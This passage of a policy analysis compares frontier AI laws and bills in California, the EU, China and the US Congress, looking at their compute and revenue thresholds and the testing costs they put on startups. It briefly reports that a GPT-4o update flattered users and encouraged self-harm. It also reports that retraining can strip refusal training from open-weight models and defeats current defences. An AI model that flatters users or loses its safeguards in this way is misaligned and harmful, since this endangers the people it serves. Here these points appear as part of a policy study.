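Falling computing prices would have exempted models from the bill, because it covered only models above both the compute and cost thresholds. Engine had argued the opposite, that cheaper computing would soon make a threshold set in 2024 apply to ordinary companies. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Once a chip-hour cost less than $1.44, that much training would have cost less than $100 million, and the model would have been exempt. Engine's warning that officials might change the compute threshold was better founded. The June version let a new state agency do so from 2027, although only the legislature could change the dollar threshold.

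Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that the bill covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of cost. It warned that the number of models above that level was growing quickly and counted at least three already. But it counted all the computing used to make those models, whereas the bill counted only the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on that scale would have cost about $52 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, far more than most startups spend adapting a model.

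The trade group Chamber of Progress argued that more startups would build on incumbents' models instead of competing with them. A startup that trained its own large model would have all of the duties, while one that built on an incumbent's model would have almost none. Any rule that places its duties on the original developer could plausibly have this effect. Here it would have influenced only startups considering a training run of more than $100 million.

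Open-source developers had a more serious problem, because the original developer remained responsible for what others did to its model. In *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against any fine-tuning below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI says a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked description of GPT-4 put its original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A developer would have had to anticipate far more fine-tuning than it takes to change a model's behaviour.

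Some open-source developers also feared that the duty to be able to shut down a model would apply to copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener said he had never intended this, and the June amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Opposition continued, including a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

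### How amendments replaced the certificate

In June, the committee removed the limited duty exemption. According to its analysis, developers had to assess a model that did not yet exist, and it made little sense to exempt some models from a law that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the finished model's risks. From 2028, developers would also need an accredited auditor's certificate before release.

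Removing the exemption probably raised costs for developers behind the frontier, even though critics had attacked it as a burden. Under the earlier text, a company that trained a large but unremarkable model could have used a benchmark comparison to avoid nearly all of the bill's duties. Under the new text, it had to do the same paperwork and hire the same auditors as the leading developers. It could still argue in its risk assessment that the model was too weak to be dangerous, but this would only simplify the assessment.

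More changes followed in August. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and directed statements of compliance to the Attorney General. Developers had to record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training. Fine-tuning a covered model brought no duties if the computing cost less than $10 million. The standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the usual test in American negligence law.

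| Text | Standard | Which developers had to meet it | Oath under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Reasonably exclude hazardous capability | Those seeking relief from other duties | Yes, before training |
| 16 April | Reasonably exclude hazardous capability | Those seeking relief, now by choice | Yes, before and after training |
| June, committee version | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | All developers of covered models | Yes |
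| August, as passed | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | All developers of covered models | No |

The reasonable care standard shifted much of the burden of proof from the developer to the state. Under the California Senate's final *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer still had to assess its model before release and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. But it did not need anyone's permission or have to prove that the model lacked a capability. If the state believed that the developer had been careless, the Attorney General had to prove it in court. The largest penalties, now 10% and 30% of computing costs, applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

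One feature of the final text could still have favoured incumbents. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of developers of "comparably powerful models". If leading companies ran an uplift trial for each new generation of models, a newcomer that relied on benchmarks would look careless. The comparison was only one of four factors, none of them conclusive, but it could have made compliance more expensive as the largest companies spent more, even if the law did not change.

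Wiener defended the bill partly by arguing that the large AI companies had already promised to do this testing voluntarily. The bill would have added little to those companies' existing costs. A new competitor that had made no such promise would have had to build a testing programme from nothing, but the bill would also have required testing from companies that the voluntary promises did not cover.

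### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) rejected the bill on 29 September 2024 in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

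Startups had complained that the bill might cover them, while Newsom objected that it left some small developers out, and it is hard to satisfy both. The size threshold spared small developers because officials could apply it without testing any models. If the law instead regulated models by their actual risk, someone would have to measure that risk, and a small developer would have to show that its model fell below the risk threshold to be exempt. Newsom did not say who should measure the risk or pay for the work. He also suggested looking at how people deploy a model, which would spare developers some testing but would work poorly for biological weapons, because a criminal can misuse a model outside any recognised high-risk setting.

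Senator Wiener had defended the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a clear way to exempt models known to be harmless. This was reasonable in 2024, since the most advanced models had used about a tenth as much computing and, according to Wiener, testers had already checked the public ones for highly hazardous capabilities. The threshold would have become less reliable as smaller models improved. Wiener's office responded to the veto by pointing out that AI companies were left with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. California adopted a narrower law a year later.

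### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also starts with a size threshold, but it gives developers a formal way to argue that their model is an exception. Article 51 applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Such a model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure:

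1. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The provider, which is the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or of learning that it will.
3. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
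4. The Commission decides. If it finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
5. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.
6. The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new and detailed reasons.

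The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the notification rules. A provider will often have to notify before it has a model to test. According to Recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies allocate computing power well in advance and so can tell before training ends that they will pass the threshold. As in California's first draft, a provider that wants an early exception has to predict what its model will be able to do.

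The provider bears the burden of persuasion, but it has an easier case to make than under the first version of SB 1047, which required developers to address whether a model could enable mass casualties. Under the EU's definition, the question is whether the model matches the most advanced ones, and a provider can address that with ordinary benchmark scores. A company that trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 should usually be able to show that the model is well behind the leaders. At the prices given earlier, a set of agent benchmarks costs about $36,000, or 0.18% of the training bill at that size.

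This makes the exception cheap for small developers to use, but qualifying for it is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model can fall further behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. A new model in late 2026 that only matched o3's virology skills of early 2025 would be far behind the frontier, but it could give a malicious user the same help as o3 could. The Commission can still designate such a model, but someone would first have to notice the danger.

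A provider that fails to win an exception can still sell its model, because the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. The Act therefore imposes the cost of testing without the strict burden of proof of a licensing system.

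### Relief for similar models and small firms

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines to clarify which companies the rules covered. Their aim is legal certainty, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but they are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). One change during drafting helped small developers considerably. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that the Commission first proposed to treat 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10²³ FLOP.

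That change raised the approximate price of training a covered model from $17,000 to $170,000, at $2.50 per chip-hour. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP mainly have to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. A small developer in this range normally does not have to test for systemic risks.

Most of the detail on testing is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, or find another adequate way to comply. The Code lists evaluation methods including benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but does not require an uplift trial for every model.

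The Code requires less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks a full assessment has found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks for the relevant risk, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The provider can then, for example, do without independent outside evaluators for that risk. This closely resembles the comparison in California's first draft, but it only reduces testing and leaves the provider's other duties in place.

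The relief may help incumbents more than newcomers, because the provider has to know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Every company knows its own earlier models this well, so one that releases a new version every few months can assess one model fully and minor updates less thoroughly. A startup with its first model has no predecessor to use, and it can hardly ever learn enough about a competitor's closed model. An open-weight model would be a better reference because its parameters are public, if someone has properly assessed it.

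Recital 109 of the Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, at a cost that is not excessive. The Code therefore allows them simpler reporting and lets them ask the Commission's AI Office for help. In EU law, these are generally companies with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in annual turnover.

Once its model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, such a startup still has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents. At the prices given earlier, the evaluation would add about 5% to its computing bill, or 15% with an uplift trial. A company that can raise $20 million for computing can probably raise another $1 million for testing, but it may struggle to find people to do the testing.

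The rules on fines are less favorable to small providers. The Act as adopted lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 million in turnover, the maximum is one and a half times its annual sales. For most other violations of the Act, small companies face whichever limit is lower, but the article on general-purpose models has no such rule. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a startup is unlikely to receive the maximum, but investors may still take it into account. California's penalties did not have this problem because they were set as a share of the model's cost.

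### The European rules in late 2026

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers more models than it did when legislators chose it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, from a much smaller number of companies. The number of models has presumably grown since, because training at that scale now costs about $20 million in computing. Mistral AI, a French company far smaller than Google or OpenAI, signed the full Code, so the Code's commitments are not only for the largest companies. But Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so its experience is weak evidence of how a startup with a single $20 million model would manage.

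No company is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. This is only weak evidence that rebuttal is difficult, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments of providers that won an exception. Some companies may also prefer not to try, because they would have to persuade a regulator that their model falls short of the best ones, which is awkward if they are telling customers the opposite.

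The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 directs it to do so when technology makes that necessary. The EU has also been revising the Act through the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify how the rules work in practice. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, extended some small-company privileges to somewhat larger companies but did not change the threshold.

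The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show how strictly the Commission will treat small providers, or how much evidence it will require from a company that asks for an exception.

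The best-known official cost estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't cover tests for dangerous capabilities. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The estimate predates the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added during later negotiations.

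### China's registration of chatbots

China has the closest thing to an AI licence in operation. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The process is formally a filing, but in practice a company needs the regulator's acceptance before launching. To meet a 2024 technical standard, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy. Testers had to put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

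Many companies have passed. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. The first group, in 2023, included the startups Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu AI alongside large companies such as Baidu. A company that builds its product on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. A market can therefore have many developers even when testing before release is compulsory, at least when the tests are cheap. However, the count leaves out companies that gave up or never applied, and the startups in the first group were unusually well funded.

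We can infer little from these results about the effects of a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can pass a content test by training its model to refuse certain questions or by adding a filter, even if the model has the underlying knowledge. In a test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators try to get past such refusals. The content test also has a far lower standard of proof. A model can pass it with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whereas showing that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A few employees can write and mark 2,000 questions for a content test in weeks, without recruiting volunteers for a laboratory trial or hiring specialists in biological weapons.

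## Size thresholds in American frontier AI law

American legislators answered the objection that testing rules hurt startups mainly by exempting small developers. After the veto of SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve the heavier duties for developers with high revenue. A bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, adds a spending test. None of these measures requires a developer to prove before release that its model is below a capability threshold.

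*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026. It found that the strictest bills failed, while those close to what AI companies already did became law.

### The state laws

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes two tiers in California's law, SB 53. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and tell employees how the law protects whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models.

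A large developer mostly chooses its own tests, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a small one that misses a reporting deadline does not face that fine.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires a more detailed framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. It also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California's law works in practice.

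| Law or bill | Duties of every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP | Further duties of larger developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Basic transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower notices | Revenue above $500 million: safety framework, quarterly summaries of internal risks | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to California's, with a more detailed framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
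| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency and incident reporting | Safety framework | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Two further tiers, with a framework, audits and an IVO | Before Congress |

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its basic tier includes any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the time it releases such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions.

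The report must also include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework. But developers in the basic tier don't need a framework, so they may have no results to report. Their testing burden is close to zero, and they mainly have to do paperwork and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers must publish a framework, set risk thresholds and assess each frontier model against them. They must also register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee and hire an independent auditor every year. This is the lowest tier with a substantial testing burden, although developers choose their own tests within minimum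 requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

A "very large frontier developer" is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an IVO. The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO reports at least every six months and must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

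Developers in all three tiers can release models without the government's approval, so a newcomer does not have to spend its investors' money while it waits for a test result. The Secretary can suspend a model only after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order.

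The spending thresholds also keep testing costs small relative to a developer's budget. If a company that has just become large spent $3 million a year on the package priced earlier and paid for three audits at an assumed $1 million each, it would spend $12 million over three years, or 1.2% of the $1 billion that put it in this tier. If a very large developer paid an IVO an assumed $30 million a year, it would spend $90 million over the same period, or 0.9% of its $10 billion.

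A growing company would have little time to adjust. The bill applies the money tests on the first day of each month. Once its initial deadlines have passed, a company that becomes large has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and one that becomes very large has 90 days to hire an IVO. The initial IVO deadline falls a year after the government licenses an IVO with room for a client, but the bill has no similar protection for companies that become very large later and have to wait for an IVO. It does require a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough IVOs to meet demand.

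The fines are also less favourable to small developers than California's. Any frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules, and each day counts as a separate violation. A university that published its report 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million, the same maximum Google would face. A court would be unlikely to fine a university that much, but a cautious university would still pay for legal advice.

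### Where four developers would fall

The table applies the tests to four hypothetical developers. It includes the thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
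|---|---|---|---|
| University with $2 billion in yearly revenue that trains one model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large, by the revenue test | Basic tier | Exempt |
| Startup with $30 million in funding | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| New laboratory that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI and has no revenue | Basic tier | Basic tier | Covered |
| Incumbent with $20 billion in yearly revenue and $15 billion in yearly AI spending | Large | Very large | Covered |

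The university would first need about $205 million for computing, so few universities will be in this position soon. If one were, its tuition and hospital fees would count as gross revenue under the FRONTIER Act's test, and it would avoid the large tier only because it had not spent $1 billion on AI. SB 53 has no spending test, so the university's revenue alone would subject it to more obligations in California than a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no customers.

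The startup is well below the state and federal threshold. Even if it spent all of its $30 million on computing at $2.95 per chip-hour, it could train with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the threshold.

Fine-tuning makes this less certain. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the original training and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a startup fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model, officials might add the original developer's computing to the startup's own. The definition of a frontier developer suggests otherwise, because it refers to companies that trained a frontier model or initiated its training. Even if officials did add it, the startup would only be in the basic tier.

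The main weakness of requiring both money tests is that the new laboratory would be exempt. It would spend $3.6 billion in three years, enough to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP for about $2 billion, but like the university, it would not need a safety framework or an audit. It could also use the model internally for years without sending the government any risk summaries. The exemption would end soon after the laboratory started selling access, because the sales threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year.

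Anthropic's proposal avoids this by requiring a company to meet only one of the financial thresholds. This helps safety, but it puts duties on a new competitor before it has income. Still, testing costs would do little competitive harm to a company that spends more than $1 billion a year.

Federal law could also move companies between tiers, because the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same subjects. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years is large under SB 53 but would be in the FRONTIER Act's basic tier. A younger company with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. Replacing SB 53 would therefore reduce duties for some established companies and add duties for some recent entrants.

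The bill's sponsors also considered a broader exemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, had a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue threshold for that category, so a non-profit laboratory with no revenue would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

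### Anthropic's draft and the 10²⁵ FLOP line

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices, as the FRONTIER Act does for very large developers. But according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the evaluators would not need licences and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

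Unlicensed evaluators could help small developers by reducing fees and queues, but the savings would come partly from worse checks. The two bills also differ less than they first appear to, because the FRONTIER Act requires licences only for IVOs. A merely large developer could hire an unlicensed auditor as long as the auditor was competent and independent. Anthropic's own June proposal had recommended exploring licences for evaluators and warned that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator.

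To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

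Both bills put the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require a court to agree first. This requirement would give a startup more protection from a mistaken order, but it would also give more protection to a large company with a dangerous model.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's scope. In an October post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the leading models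 use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

Sacks would have a good case if the compute threshold were the only test. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $20 million in computing, which the startup with $30 million could just afford. Many more companies could afford it after a few years of falling prices.

But the June proposal behind the draft, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), recommended that a developer have duties only if it passed one of the two money tests as well as the compute test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the leaked draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said it left out some of what the company wanted, so the thresholds in the two documents may not all match.

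Sacks's prediction is wrong for most startups if the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests, and much more plausible if it drops them. With the tests in place, cheaper computing would let these startups cross 10²⁵ FLOP, but they would remain exempt until they had $500 million in AI revenue, a figure the framework adjusts for inflation, or spent $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

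Sacks's objection would still apply to some successful startups. Suppose a company has $600 million in annual revenue from AI programming tools and trains its own model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leaders used. It would need outside evaluations and a risk report every six months. If these cost $10 million a year, or 1.7% of its revenue, the company could afford them, but its model may be too weak to justify them.

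Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's proposals on the same grounds. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said in August that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or spending. Anthropic has also raised its suggested revenue threshold. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, mentioned about $100 million a year, a fifth of the June 2026 figure.

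*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a personal essay, accepts that Anthropic's thresholds would spare small laboratories but argues that they would create a "permissioned frontier", in which startups could experiment freely until they were big enough to compete, then would need the kind of safety department that incumbents already have. This criticism fits Anthropic's framework better than the FRONTIER Act. One option in the framework would let the government stop a developer from deploying further models until it had completed a missing evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers need only a current registration, which does not require government approval.

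### Cheaper computing and a fixed line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing becomes cheaper and companies train larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the one before.

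Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of June 2025. GPT-4, usually considered the first of them, came out in March 2023, so companies had released about 13 a year. They would have to release about 21 a year from mid-2025 to the end of 2028 to reach even the low end of the forecast, and almost 80 a year to reach the high end.

The number of companies covered should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release several models above a threshold. The effect on startups also depends on the duties that crossing the threshold triggers. Under the FRONTIER Act, another hundred models above 10²⁶ FLOP might bring in dozens of new developers, but any that stayed below the financial thresholds would only have to file reports. Under a law that required full testing and had no financial threshold, every new developer would have to pay for all of it.

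Ordinary startups may not reach 10²⁶ FLOP for some time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of training at that level would take more than six years to fall from $205 million to $20 million. Prices may not fall steadily. The $205 million figure is based on the late November 2026 price of renting an H100, $2.95 an hour, which was higher than the $2.50 in Hugging Face's earlier estimate even though the chip was several years old.

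The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and requires a review at least every two years. Any increase must take into account changes such as inflation, better algorithms and the cost of training. Raising the thresholds could keep the rules from spreading to startups as computing gets cheaper. But the Under Secretary doesn't have to raise them, and a new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

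A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule for models trained with at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest model so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep regulation focused on a small group of leading developers, and companies that fell behind would drop out without asking for an exemption.

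A moving threshold, though, shares a drawback with the EU's definition of systemic risk. A model can fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous, so the rule would stop covering such models just as more companies became able to make them.

### Dangerous models below the line

Exemptions based on compute become less safe as developers learn to get the same ability from less training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that first appeared in a 10²⁷ FLOP model would be possible with 10²⁶ FLOP after about 27 months and with 10²⁵ after about 53.

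The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to skill in biology or hacking. It is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, so the first tenfold reduction could take from 17 to 47 months. Even at the slowest rate in that range, training a model with today's leading abilities would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP within about four years.

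Some very capable models have already been well below the American threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters that are active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and a third of Anthropic's lower one. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3 with comparatively little extra training and released it in January 2025. R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula.

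Both models' strong results in programming show that training compute can be a poor guide to how models rank. A regulator in early 2025 who looked only at compute would have placed R1 far behind models it matched. The results don't show that either model was dangerous, and both are old by the standards of late 2026.

Training compute also misses some ways a model can gain ability. A user can give a finished model more time and computing power to work on a problem. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's answers, and the computing that went into the stronger model may not count toward a threshold. Anthropic's framework recommends that companies report unauthorised distillation to the government, but the distilling company could remain below every threshold.

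The FRONTIER Act is poorly equipped to deal with this because officials can only raise its thresholds. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but if an official found that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP had become dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. The emergency power would not cover them either, because it applies only to frontier models. The Act lists better algorithms as a factor to consider when changing a threshold, but they are usually a reason to lower it.

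State legislatures might not be able to fill the gap either. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws like SB 53. It preserves laws of general application and rules for those who use AI. A state law requiring audits of small but dangerous models would probably be blocked because it would be too close to the federal rules.

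Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may need less computing power in the future, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. It would also have a government agency review the coverage rules every year. The leaked draft appears less flexible. Hashim reports that it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model.

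Under a capability threshold, someone would have to test small developers' models, which is also the problem with regulating models by their actual risk, as Newsom wanted. LawAI recommends using compute as an initial filter and calls capability evaluations a promising complement. Legislators could require an inexpensive screening test at a lower compute threshold and reserve uplift trials for models that do well on it. At the prices given earlier, the screening would add less than 2% to the computing bill even for a 10²⁴ FLOP model.

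That would be a modest burden for most companies that can train such models, although the screening would need questions about biology and hacking that the cheap agent benchmarks lack. It would not cover a specialised model trained with much less computing power, and a threshold low enough to cover every such model would also cover many harmless ones.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft remains a proposal without a bill number. After the leak, the company promised to rewrite the section that would override state laws, and Cimino said the company was open to discussing the standard for blocking a model. Around the start of December, Amodei again asked for federal rules, but his ideas have met with little enthusiasm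 outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

The next Congress may start from a different bill. In September, Semafor reported growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill whose text was not yet public. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had called for the government to certify new models. Certification could add the release test that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Its cost to startups would depend on what they had to show and whether small developers were exempt.

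## Open-weight developers and university laboratories

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are the same for a developer that publishes its model's weights and one that keeps the model on its own servers. But a developer that publishes weights needs stronger evidence of safety, because it has to test what other people could turn the model into.

### Why open release needs stronger evidence

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download that model more than 3 million times a month. A host can also watch for misuse, ban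 users and filter dangerous requests, but anyone who runs downloaded weights can switch the filters off without the developer knowing.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little lasting protection, because users can retrain it. Researchers have designed defences against retraining, but Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the model's parameters) when other teams attack them.

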